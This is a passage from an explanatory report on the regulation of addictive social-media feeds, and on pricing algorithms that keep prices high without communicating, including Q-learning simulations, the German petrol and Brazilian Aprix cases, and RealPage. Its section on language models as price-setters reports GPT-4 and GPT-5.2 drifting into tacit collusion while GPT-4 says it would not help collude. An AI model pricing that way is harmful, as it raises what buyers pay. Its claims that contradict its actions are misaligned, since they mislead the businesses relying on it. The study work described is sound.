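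According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, the same ruling found that Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms and engagement features. The accounts are compatible if Biedscheid thought that Meta could be liable for harm from its algorithm but that he couldn't dictate a new one. A company that has to pay for the harm still has a reason to change its algorithm without being ordered to.

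Also in August, Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory for up to about $18 billion. IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law* reports that the terms include a default limit of two hours a day for under-18s and restrictions at night. Teenagers can choose a feed without algorithmic ranking, and parents can make it the default. Part of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and making matching payments, which neither has agreed to do.

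### California's "addictive feeds"

California's SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, applies to users under 18. Broadly, it defines a feed as addictive if the feed selects or orders other users' posts using information about the user or the user's device, such as what the user watched before. A list of posts from accounts a child has chosen to follow is exempt if no other personal data affects it.

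A platform needs a parent's verifiable consent to show a minor a feed designed to hold attention or to send them notifications at certain times. According to Stanciuc's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (2026), the default limit is one hour a day and platforms must assess users' ages by 2027.

The definition depends on whether a feed uses information about the user, not on whether the feed is hard to stop using. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from Twitter users' own answers would therefore probably count as addictive. A list of the most argued-over posts in California would not count if every child saw the same list.

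Meta, Google and TikTok asked a federal court to block the law. Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 because he thought they were unlikely to prove that their personalised feeds were protected speech. He refused again on 21 August, as Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reported. The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, which will probably hear the case in spring 2027.

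California's AB 1709, a stricter law signed on 10 September, bars platforms from giving under-16s personalised feeds or autoplay even if their parents agree. The three companies sued on 4 November. In the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026), TikTok's lawyers describe a mother who has set a 30-minute limit for her 15-year-old daughter and approves of a feed that introduces her to musicians and science teachers, a choice AB 1709 would take away.

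The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. On 3 December the state's lawyers told a federal judge that California would not voluntarily delay it, arguing that the companies had waited too long to sue (Atkins, 2026, *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits*).

### Is a personalised feed speech?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation of content as protected expression but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected too. Davila classed the companies' feeds as the latter kind, calling such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He reasoned that banning posts about self-harm expresses a moral judgement, whereas a platform recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them.

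Masnick (2026), in *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment*, replies that deciding what will interest someone is an opinion, and that publishers and shops make such decisions all the time. According to MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts* (2026), a group of law professors has told the Ninth Circuit that the First Amendment also protects judgements about which messages belong together.

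The feeds examined so far reflect only the behaviour that companies chose to count, so "mirror" is a poor description of them. Staff at Twitter and Facebook decided how much each reaction counted, and the posts that X amplified tended to conflict slightly with users' own values.

That helps the companies, because choosing what to count is a human judgement, but a judgement needn't express anything. If a company raises a weight because tests show that people then stay longer, it has made a commercial decision without telling its users anything. Davila's conclusion could be right even without his metaphor.

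Each side makes claims that are hard to reconcile. The companies describe a feed as other people's content when they invoke Section 230 and as their own expression when they invoke the First Amendment. California has to argue that a feed is too passive to count as speech but active enough to harm children. An analysis on Mondaq suggests that if a feed really is passive, Section 230 should protect it.

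California might win even if feeds count as speech. On 14 October the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, let Florida enforce a law that bars under-14s from having social media accounts and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. According to The Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026), the court agreed that the law regulates speech but thought it probably served an important interest without restricting speech too much. If the Ninth Circuit takes that approach to California's law, the evidence of harm will matter more than whether feeds count as speech.

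### Evidence on habit and self-control

California told the Ninth Circuit that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children" (quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court*, 2026). The evidence that these feeds form habits is much stronger than the evidence that they cause harm.

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran an experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a random subset $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave a random subset a tool for setting their own daily limits, with no payment for using it.

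| Group and period | Change in daily use |
|---|---|
| Paid to cut down, during the payments | −56 minutes |
| Paid to cut down, next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| Paid to cut down, three weeks after that | −12 minutes |
| Able to set limits, over 12 weeks | −22 minutes |

About a third of the reduction remained in the three weeks after the money stopped, and about a fifth in the three weeks after that. This suggests that using these apps is habit-forming, because otherwise people should have gone back to their old level of use immediately. The limits point to a problem of self-control, because someone who is content with their use has no reason to restrict it. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

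This is strong evidence that many adults use their phones more than they want to, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the crisps. It doesn't show that the extra time makes them ill. When Allcott and a different team paid people to leave Facebook for a month in 2018, their wellbeing improved by only about 0.09 standard deviations. The phone experiment also didn't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of autoplay, notifications or messages from friends. Ranking probably accounts for some of the extra time, since people given chronological feeds in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram trial used those platforms less.

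Masnick says the science doesn't support calling feeds addictive, and that the label may harm people by convincing them they are helpless. He adds that the US Surgeon General's report on children and social media, which California cited, also found benefits for many. He is right that a habit is not a clinical addiction, but he underrates the evidence that people struggle to control their use.

His doubts about harm to children are harder to answer. The large feed experiments at Facebook and X studied adults, so they can't show what a personalised feed does to a 13-year-old. A trial that removed personalised ranking from some teenagers' feeds for several months would be far more informative than another verdict. It could still miss severe harm to a few children if most were unaffected.

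### Europe's rules and TikTok's design

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates recommender systems for adults as well as children. Online platforms, except those run by small firms, must explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others. They needn't publish numerical weights. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. Every year, these platforms must assess serious risks from their design, including risks to mental health, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce them.

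If Ruth lived in the EU, she could therefore ask TikTok for videos that weren't chosen based on what she had watched. The personalised feed would still be the default, and many people keep the default. The Commission can use the duties on risk to challenge the default itself.

In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the Act through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night, and describes its screen-time tools as easy to dismiss. Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that a tool people can set for themselves does reduce use, so better-designed tools might help.

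In a second preliminary finding, on 6 November, the Commission argued that the "For You" algorithm shows people who watch videos about sadness or body image more of them, and that this can worsen anxiety and eating disorders. It called this a rabbit hole, but here the term mainly means repetition, not the increasingly extreme videos described in the claim about YouTube. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny* reports that the Commission thinks the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' requests to see less of something. A girl who taps "not interested" on a weight-loss video but watches the next one to the end may therefore keep getting similar ones.

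The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users say they want. A senior official acknowledged that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). Without viewing time, TikTok might give more weight to comments and shares, which favor provocative posts on other platforms.

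TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In July the Commission also told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

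### Objective, interface or age

| Measure | Objective or data used for ranking | Interface and time | Users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Explanation of main parameters; option without profiling | Reduction of risks from design | All ages |
| Commission's February findings on TikTok | Adapt the recommender | Phase out infinite scroll; effective breaks | All ages |
| Commission's November findings on TikTok | Drop viewing time; rely more on stated preferences | Easier user controls | All ages |
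| SB 976 | No personalised feed without parental consent | One-hour default; limits on notifications | Under 18 |
| AB 1709 | No personalised feed | No autoplay | Under 16 |
| New Mexico's order | None | 90 hours a month; warnings; limits on notifications | Under 18 |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Optional feed without algorithmic ranking | Two-hour default; restrictions at night | Under 18 |
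| Florida's law | None | None | Under 14 barred; parental consent at 14 and 15 |

The Commission's November proposal comes closest of these measures to changing a feed's objective, because it would alter which behaviour TikTok's algorithm rewards. California's laws restrict the data a feed can use but let a platform use the remaining data to maximise whatever it likes. A time limit does not change the ranking, so a teenager limited to two hours a day can still spend that time on a feed built to maximise viewing time.

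The American measures also depend on platforms knowing which users are children, so platforms may have to ask adults for proof of age too. Biedscheid concluded that a federal law on children's privacy prevented him from ordering stricter age checks for young children.

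## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Competition normally protects buyers from pricing algorithms that maximise profit, because a seller who charges too much loses customers to a cheaper rival. But economists and regulators worry about algorithms that learn from experience not to undercut each other, even though nobody has told them to cooperate and they can't communicate.

This would be tacit collusion, in which sellers hold prices above the competitive price without any agreement. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price while rivals keep theirs. Competition law applies mostly to agreements, so it usually doesn't cover tacit collusion. In the UK, the CMA may still be able to act through a market investigation, which doesn't require proof that the sellers reached an understanding.

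### Why undercutting may not pay

Suppose two bakeries on Ruth's high street sell similar loaves to 100 potential customers a day, and each loaf costs £1 to make. Most customers prefer a cheaper loaf, some like one bakery better, and some will buy nothing if both charge too much. The figures below come from the market model in the two main experiments on learning algorithms, with prices in pounds.

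At the competitive price of £1.47, about 94 people buy a loaf and each bakery earns £22.29 a day. At the monopoly price of £1.92, which a single owner of both bakeries would choose, only 73 people buy, but each bakery earns £33.75. If one bakery then cuts its price to £1.66 for a day while the other stays at £1.92, the one that cut its price earns £40.99 and its rival earns £20.20.

| What the first bakery does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
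|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price at £1.92 | £33.75 | £33.75 | £33.75 | £33.75 | £135.00 |
| Cuts for a day, and its rival doesn't react | £40.99 | £33.75 | £33.75 | £33.75 | £142.24 |
| Cuts for a day, and a two-day price war follows | £40.99 | £22.29 | £22.29 | £33.75 | £119.32 |

The cut brings in an extra £7.24 once, while each day at the competitive price costs the bakery £11.46. Even a one-day price war would wipe out the gain, provided that the bakery cares about tomorrow's profit. Let δ be the value to the bakery today of £1 earned tomorrow. If the price war never ended, keeping the price high would pay whenever

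δ > (40.99 − 33.75) / (40.99 − 22.29) = 0.39

So the two bakeries can keep prices high without promising each other anything, as long as each sees the other's prices, expects a price cut to bring retaliation, and values a pound earned tomorrow at more than 39p today.

### Learning a price by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning programs set prices in this market. The programs used Q-learning, the same method Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their simulated recommender. The programs started with no information about demand and no instruction to cooperate.

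In each period, both programs set their prices at the same time. Each could choose from 15 prices, ranging from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price. Each program kept a record of only the previous period's two prices. For each of the 225 possible pairs (15 × 15), it also kept an estimate of the profit that each of its own 15 prices would eventually bring, so its strategy was a table of 3,375 numbers.

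After each period, the program corrected the entry it had just used:

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry available next)

The learning rate, α, sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and it was 0.15 in the main experiment. Suppose both sellers have just charged £1.92, and the program's entry for charging £1.92 again is 600. The program charges that price and earns £33.75, and the best entry for the situation it now faces is 640. If δ is 0.95, the experience gives a value of 33.75 + 0.95 × 640 = 641.75, and the entry rises by 15% of the difference, to about 606.

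The last term in the rule lets a program learn that cutting its price is unwise. If its rival tends to charge less after a cut, the cut brings a high profit at first but leads to a situation where all the entries are lower. After the program has tried the cut enough times, the entry for cutting falls below the entry for keeping the price the same.

A program has to try prices that look bad to learn whether they really are. At first the programs chose entirely at random. The chance of a random choice then fell to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. They treated learning as complete once neither program's top-rated price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row.

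### The share of possible extra profit

The researchers measured the outcome by a profit gain:

profit gain = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

Here π is the average profit per seller after learning, πN is the profit at the competitive price, and πM is the profit at the monopoly price. The profit gain is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. In the main experiment it averaged 0.85. At that level, each bakery would make a profit of £22.29 + 0.85 × £11.46, or about £32 a day. Across 10,000 combinations of learning and exploration settings, the profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90.

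Prices below the monopoly level can produce profits like these. In nearly a fifth of the sessions where both programs settled on the same price, that price was 1.78. At £1.78 a loaf, each bakery would collect 87 per cent of the possible extra profit. Ruth would pay 21 per cent more than the competitive price, and 83 people would buy bread instead of 94, even though their preferences hadn't changed.

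| Version of the experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's costs are a quarter of the other's | 71% |
| Demand varies at random, moderately or strongly | 80% or 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| A second seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Two sellers who care little about the future (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

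In older laboratory experiments, people often colluded tacitly with two sellers, rarely with three, and almost never with four or more. The results of more recent experiments with people are less clear, but 56 per cent with four sellers is still striking.

The last row of the table helps test whether the threat of a price war kept prices high. Sellers who care little about the future have no reason to fear one, and programs set up this way charged close to the competitive price. They also did so when the researchers removed their memory of past prices, which made retaliation impossible.

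### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a program that has learned badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until both programs had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period to whatever level would earn it the most immediately. That program then went back to following its own table.

The other program cut its price too in the next period. Prices then climbed gradually, and in most cases the price war ended within five to seven periods. When the sellers had settled at 1.78, the responding program dropped its price to about 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the forced cut. This retaliation made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When sellers started at 1.78, the program that cut first typically lost 3 to 4 per cent of its total profit, with later profits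 discounted.

After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before prices recovered. That is what programs that had learned to retaliate would do, whereas a system drifting back to its resting point wouldn't make the further cuts. Retaliation was also harsher under the settings that produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. These results are strong evidence that the programs had learned something that works like a cartel, at least in this simulated market.

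The retaliation was fairly mild. Prices stayed well above the competitive level even during the price war, and the programs never learned the permanent price war that economists often use in their models. The programs tried random prices while they learned, so permanent retaliation would soon have left both sellers stuck at low prices.

### Language models as price-setters

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the tables with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 and kept the rest of the market much the same. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models they tried that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor.

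In each of 300 periods, each seller's model received its unit cost, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous period. It then explained its reasoning, updated its notes and set a price. The prompt didn't mention that the rival was a computer, and the two models could communicate only through their prices.

Both versions of the instructions made long-run profit the top priority. One repeated this and warned against undermining profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation.

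Across 21 runs with each version, prices ended above the competitive level. With the wording about profit, they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum. The reminder about lower prices made a difference even though it supplied no missing information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh copies of the model whether undercutting usually sells more, the answer was yes 20 times out of 20 under both sets of instructions.

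| Sellers' model and instructions | Average price | Average profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting mentioned | 1.69 | 28.62 | 55% |
| The same, but told that earlier profit is better | 1.69 | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, long-run profit stressed | 1.79 | 27.19 | 43% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 | 100% |

The profit gains in this table come from applying Calvano and colleagues' formula to the averages that Fish and colleagues report. In spring 2025 Fish and colleagues tested the instruction to prefer earlier profit, and it made almost no difference. That isn't very surprising. Preferring earlier profit might encourage undercutting, but the instruction didn't say how strong the preference should be, and only a very impatient bakery would gain by starting a price war.

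In February 2026 the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, using the wording that stressed profit. Prices again ended well above the competitive level, at an average of 1.79. If both sellers had always charged that price, each would have earned about 32, but they earned only 27. Prices must therefore have differed widely between sellers or between runs, so the newer model seems to have raised prices without coordinating them especially well. In a 2025 follow-up paper, Fish and other colleagues found the same tendency towards high prices, to varying degrees, in several other models, including versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

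Algorithms can also avoid competing by dividing up markets. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that decided how much of several goods to produce. The models split the markets among themselves, again without communicating directly.

### What the models wrote about price wars

GPT-4 may have kept prices high to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues searched its plans for sentences about price wars and found 239, of which 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a war than to starting one. Such sentences were more common with the prompt wording that produced higher prices, but they were rare overall, as the plans contained more than 88,000 sentences.

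A model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so the researchers tested whether the model's plans affected its prices. They rewound the runs to an early period, replaced the plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the model set the price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. Both effects were small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The researchers also erased the model's other notes each time, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

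Actual retaliation was weak. With the wording about profit, a seller's price fell by about 1p on average after its rival had cut by 10p, and with the other wording it fell by about 0.2p. The seller then raised its price again only gradually. If one of the bakeries cut its price from £1.92 to £1.66 for a day and its rival reacted as GPT-4 did with the profit wording, the reaction would, by a rough calculation, cost the first bakery about £2.60 over the following days, much less than the £7.24 it gained. A cut that large might provoke a stronger reaction than these averages suggest, but GPT-4 seems to have tended to avoid price wars.

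This makes the behaviour hard for a seller to notice. When asked, GPT-4 said it would not help a user collude, and a shopkeeper acting in good faith might believe it. Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, warned companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." According to Fish and colleagues, several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, though their software may not behave as GPT-4 did in the experiment.

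### Would the same thing happen in a real market?

Q-learning programs take a very long time to learn from scratch. With settings in the middle of the range that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed an average of 850,000 periods, or about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Fish and colleagues cite other researchers who say that competitors could also exploit such a program.

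Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before learning is complete, and that a company could train its program in a simulation first. They tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though that could still mean tens of thousands of price changes. Language models weaken the objection much more, since they reached high prices within 300 periods, which is under ten months for a shop that sets its prices once a day.

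It is harder to know how much the results depend on the market and the software. Calvano and colleagues changed many features of their market, but only one at a time, and they didn't test lasting cost changes that affect one seller. Suppose flour becomes cheaper for one bakery and it lowers its price. If the other bakery's program responds as it would to any undercutting, by lowering its own price, the two could repeatedly fall into price wars. The main experiments also used identical programs, whereas real sellers buy or build different ones. When Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. However, the CMA cites a 2026 paper by Jussi Keppo and colleagues which found that more AI agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion.

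Other critics suspect that high prices in simulations reflect poor learning. Calvano and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier study in which programs chose how much to produce. Programs with no memory and no concern for the future had no way to punish a rival, yet they restricted output even more than the others did, which looks more like a mistake than collusion.

Calvano and colleagues' own programs did much better. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was the best possible response to the other's, and on average a program could have gained only 0.2 per cent by switching to the best strategy. The programs' tables were less accurate for situations that seldom arose, and the average loss across all situations was 1.8 per cent. Together with the forced price cut, these figures make poor learning an unconvincing explanation for the results.

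The criticism applies more strongly to the language models. They sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, and their average retaliation was probably too weak to deter a rival. When one seller had the wording about profit and the other had the wording about undercutting, the second earned more. Ruth pays the same for her bread whether the programs have learned to retaliate or simply charge too much. But the high price is likely to last longer if they retaliate, because undercutting a program that doesn't retaliate is profitable, and a rival will probably try it eventually.

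### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol is a good product for testing these ideas outside a simulation, because a litre is much the same everywhere and stations compete mainly with their neighbours. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The study had detailed price records but no list of the stations that used the software.

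They therefore inferred adoption from the prices. They looked for sudden, lasting breaks in several features of each station's pricing that software would be likely to change. For example, a station that had changed its price a few times a day might start changing it much more often. Most breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports this approach, though the method probably misclassified some stations.

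A manager might buy pricing software when business is already improving, and the software would then seem to have caused the higher profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, because headquarters' decision depends less on conditions around any one station. The method could still mislead if brands that adopted the software also changed something else at the same time.

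Margins, meaning what a station earns on each litre after its costs, rose only at stations that had local competitors. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported on markets with exactly two stations:

| Stations using the software | Change in the market's margins |
|---|---|
| One of the two | None |
| Both | +28% |

The increase applies to the margin, not to the price at the pump. If a station earned 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.40, a 28 per cent rise in that margin would add 2.8 cents, or 2 per cent, to the price.

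The pattern of price increases is more informative than their size. Stations with no competitors did not benefit from the software, and neither did stations that adopted it alone. Both should have benefited if the software simply helped them judge demand. The findings fit tacit collusion, which requires both sellers to keep their prices high. This is the best evidence so far that pricing algorithms have weakened competition in a real market.

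The evidence from German petrol stations doesn't establish that the algorithms learned to collude by themselves. Nobody observed the programs retaliating, as Calvano and colleagues could in their simulation. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) describes the German software as a third party's algorithm. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, its program might have raised their prices jointly. RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing American landlords, is accused of doing the same with rents.

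Harrington proposes a test for such an agreement. If sellers have agreed to use a supplier's program to keep prices up, its users' average prices should rise as more of their competitors adopt it, whereas without an agreement they shouldn't change. The German results seem to fit the first prediction, but two separate programs that had each learned to retaliate would produce the same pattern. The test may therefore help detect coordinated prices but not show how the coordination came about.

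### The Aprix case in Brazil

*Premium, Regular, or Collusive?* (Oliveira Neto, 2026) describes a case that Brazil's competition authority, CADE, brought against Aprix, a start-up that sells pricing software to petrol stations. The software combined a client's costs, prices and sales with competitors' pump prices from public sources. Each day it recommended a price, which the station's manager could accept or reject.

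Aprix used the reasoning from the bakery example in its marketing. It explained in a brochure how a price war could leave every station worse off, and in a webinar it advised clients, "Lowering price almost never pays off. Resist!" Calvano and colleagues' programs had to learn by trial and error what Aprix told its clients directly.

CADE's economists analysed weekly prices from January 2015 to May 2022. They compared price changes at Aprix's clients with those at other stations in the same municipality. They didn't know exactly when each client had started using the software, so they used early 2020 instead, when Aprix reportedly expanded its client base by 500 per cent.

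| Fuel | Estimated increase per litre | Share of the earlier price |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol | R$0.02–0.03 | 0.5–0.8% |
| Ethanol | R$0.02–0.03 | 0.7–1.1% |
| Diesel | R$0.01–0.04 | 0.3–1.3% |
| Natural gas | No consistent effect | – |

CADE's economists called the increases low and warned that Aprix's software may not have caused them, because other factors can influence prices. Their method assumes that without the software, prices at the two groups of stations would have moved in parallel. The pandemic also began in early 2020 and may have affected the two groups differently. Oliveira Neto adds that the increase could have come from each station independently pricing better, without collusion.

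The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. Suppose the software led clients to raise petrol prices by 5 centavos (R$0.05), and nearby stations, facing less competition, raised theirs by 3. The comparison would show an increase of only 2 centavos, although drivers were paying more at both. Clients that joined after early 2020 would also lower the estimate, because the study counted them as users before they had the software.

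The German figure of 28 per cent is a share of the margin and the Brazilian figure of 0.8 per cent is a share of the price, so the results differ less than the percentages suggest. If a Brazilian station earned R$0.40 a litre, an extra R$0.02 to R$0.03 would raise its margin by 5 to 7.5 per cent, still well below the German figure for markets where both stations had adopted. But the Brazilian study compared clients with non-clients, so its estimate mixes places where Aprix had one client with places where it had several. A breakdown by the number of local clients would make the comparison fairer.

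The case ended in a settlement in April 2026, without a ruling on whether Aprix had broken the law. Aprix agreed to pay about R$70,800, to keep its clients' pricing data separate and not to require clients to follow its recommendations. It must also tell CADE when a group of its clients reaches a 20 per cent share of a municipal market, but it does not have to redesign its algorithm.

Aprix also gave CADE its source code, which could provide evidence that the price records can't. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could run a company's pricing program in a simulation of its market. In such a simulation, CADE's staff could lower one station's price and see whether the program recommends that neighbouring stations retaliate.

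## RealPage: one rent-setting program for competing landlords

Two sellers with separate pricing programs can keep prices high only if each program learns how the other responds. A single program that recommends prices to both sellers could pick the two prices that earn them the most together. Economists and courts have been trying to determine whether RealPage, a software company in Richardson, Texas, did this for American landlords.

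*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) estimates that landlords used RealPage's pricing software for about 4.2 million homes in 2023. That was a tenth of all rented homes in metropolitan areas, but over 30 per cent of those in buildings with 20 or more units.

### From lease records to a recommended rent

RealPage has sold three pricing programs: YieldStar, the newer AI Revenue Management (AIRM), and Lease Rent Options (LRO), which it bought from a competitor in 2017. YieldStar and AIRM took data from the software landlords used to run their buildings. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' responses to them, and occupancy forecasts. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the two programs used this confidential information to recommend rents to competing landlords. LRO relied on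 figures that landlords typed in themselves.

AIRM's models predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a particular building and how likely a current tenant was to renew. The program used these predictions to estimate supply and demand in the building, then recommended a rent. The manager saw a dashboard with two options, "Accept Rates" and "Review Rates".

RealPage says landlords were free to change or ignore its recommendations. Calder-Wang and Kim cite reporting that managers accepted 80 to 90 per cent of them, which could mean that managers felt pressure to comply or thought the advice was good. The software also had an auto-accept setting, which applied recommendations without a manager approving each one.

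The Justice Department objected to special rules that could override the models. One used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling for each rent, but the program could exceed the ceiling. With a floor of £950 and a ceiling of £1,150, for example, it could recommend £1,200 but never £900. Another rule raised the rent for a type of flat once the building had let its target number of them.

### How an empty flat can pay

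Property managers often try to keep a building full. RealPage's software aimed for revenue, which can mean charging more and leaving some flats empty.

Suppose Ruth rents a flat in one of two similar blocks of 100 flats, each with a different owner. Each owner can set the monthly rent at £900, £1,000 or £1,100. The figures are invented and leave out running costs.

| Rent in first block | Rent in second block | Flats let in first block | First owner's income |
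|---|---|---|---|
| £900 | £1,000 | 100 | £90,000 |
| £1,000 | £1,000 | 94 | £94,000 |
| £1,100 | £1,000 | 83 | £91,300 |
| £1,100 | £1,100 | 88 | £96,800 |

At £1,000 the first owner has six empty flats but earns £4,000 more than with a full building at £900, without any cooperation from the second owner. If the first owner alone went up to £1,100, they would earn less than at £1,000, because six more tenants would leave the area and five would move to the second block. If both blocks charge £1,100, those five have no reason to move, and each owner has 12 empty flats and earns £96,800.

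A program would recommend £1,000 if it looked for the best rent for each owner separately, and £1,100 to both if it maximised their combined income. Either owner could then earn £99,000 by returning to £1,000 while the other stayed at £1,100, because it would take some of the other's tenants. The higher rent therefore lasts only if both keep accepting the recommendation.

RealPage hasn't published its formula, so economists have had to infer from rents and vacancies which of these its software did.

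### Separating coordination from better forecasting

Calder-Wang and Kim studied apartment buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They used old industry surveys, press releases and social media to work out which management companies used which software. Better forecasting should leave different patterns in the data than coordination would.

| Comparison | If the software forecasts better | If the software coordinates rents |
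|---|---|---|
| Users and non-users in a weak market | Users charge less and fill more flats | Users charge more and fill fewer flats |
| Users and non-users in a strong market | Users charge more and fill fewer flats | Users charge more and fill fewer flats |
| Users with more neighbours on the same software | Rents and occupancy move in the same direction | Rents are higher and occupancy is lower |

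During the recession of 2008 to 2010, landlords who used the program charged lower rents than non-users with similar buildings and filled more of their flats. This is strong evidence of better forecasting. After 2013, users charged more and had more vacancies, which fits both better forecasting and coordination between landlords.

The comparison between neighbourhoods suggests coordination. Where more buildings used the same software, those buildings charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. Growing demand for a neighbourhood should have raised occupancy instead. The number of neighbours using the competing program made no detectable difference. Higher running costs in some neighbourhoods could still produce this pattern.

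Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how renters in ten cities choose a home. They estimated that a typical building loses about 3.3 per cent of its tenants if it alone raises its rent by 1 per cent, but that the buildings in the data would lose only about 1.3 per cent if they all did the same. From these estimates, they calculated how far above cost landlords would set rents if each maximised its own profit, and how far if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit.

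Subtracting the markup implied by each theory from the actual rent gives the cost a building must have if that theory is right. The number of similar buildings nearby affects how much a landlord can charge above cost, but it shouldn't affect the cost. The researchers therefore favoured the theory whose implied costs were less closely related to factors such as the number of similar buildings nearby.

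For 2009 to 2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among YieldStar's users (a score of 2.93, where above 1.96 is significant) and among LRO's users (2.67). It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2018 and 2019, after RealPage had bought LRO, the result for all users together was inconclusive (1.48), which is consistent with RealPage's claim that the two programs still ran separately.

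The researchers estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each flat priced with the software in 2019. It would have added $53 if users of both programs had coordinated with each other. At $25, the cost across 4.2 million homes is about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper says $1.5 billion. This figure leaves out any rent increases that non-users may have made in response.

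The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a much higher $70 a month, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. That figure is not independent of Calder-Wang and Kim's, because the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) took its estimates of renters' behaviour from an earlier version of their paper. In that version, a typical building lost 4.8 per cent of its tenants for a 1 per cent rise in rent. The large revision since then is a reason to treat the $25 figure with some caution too.

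The test also can't show how coordination came about. RealPage might have programmed its software to maximise joint profit. The software could also have set rents too high because it ignored competitors' reactions or underestimated how many tenants would leave, in which case landlords might have charged coordinated rents without anyone intending it.

### The case that shared data lowers rents

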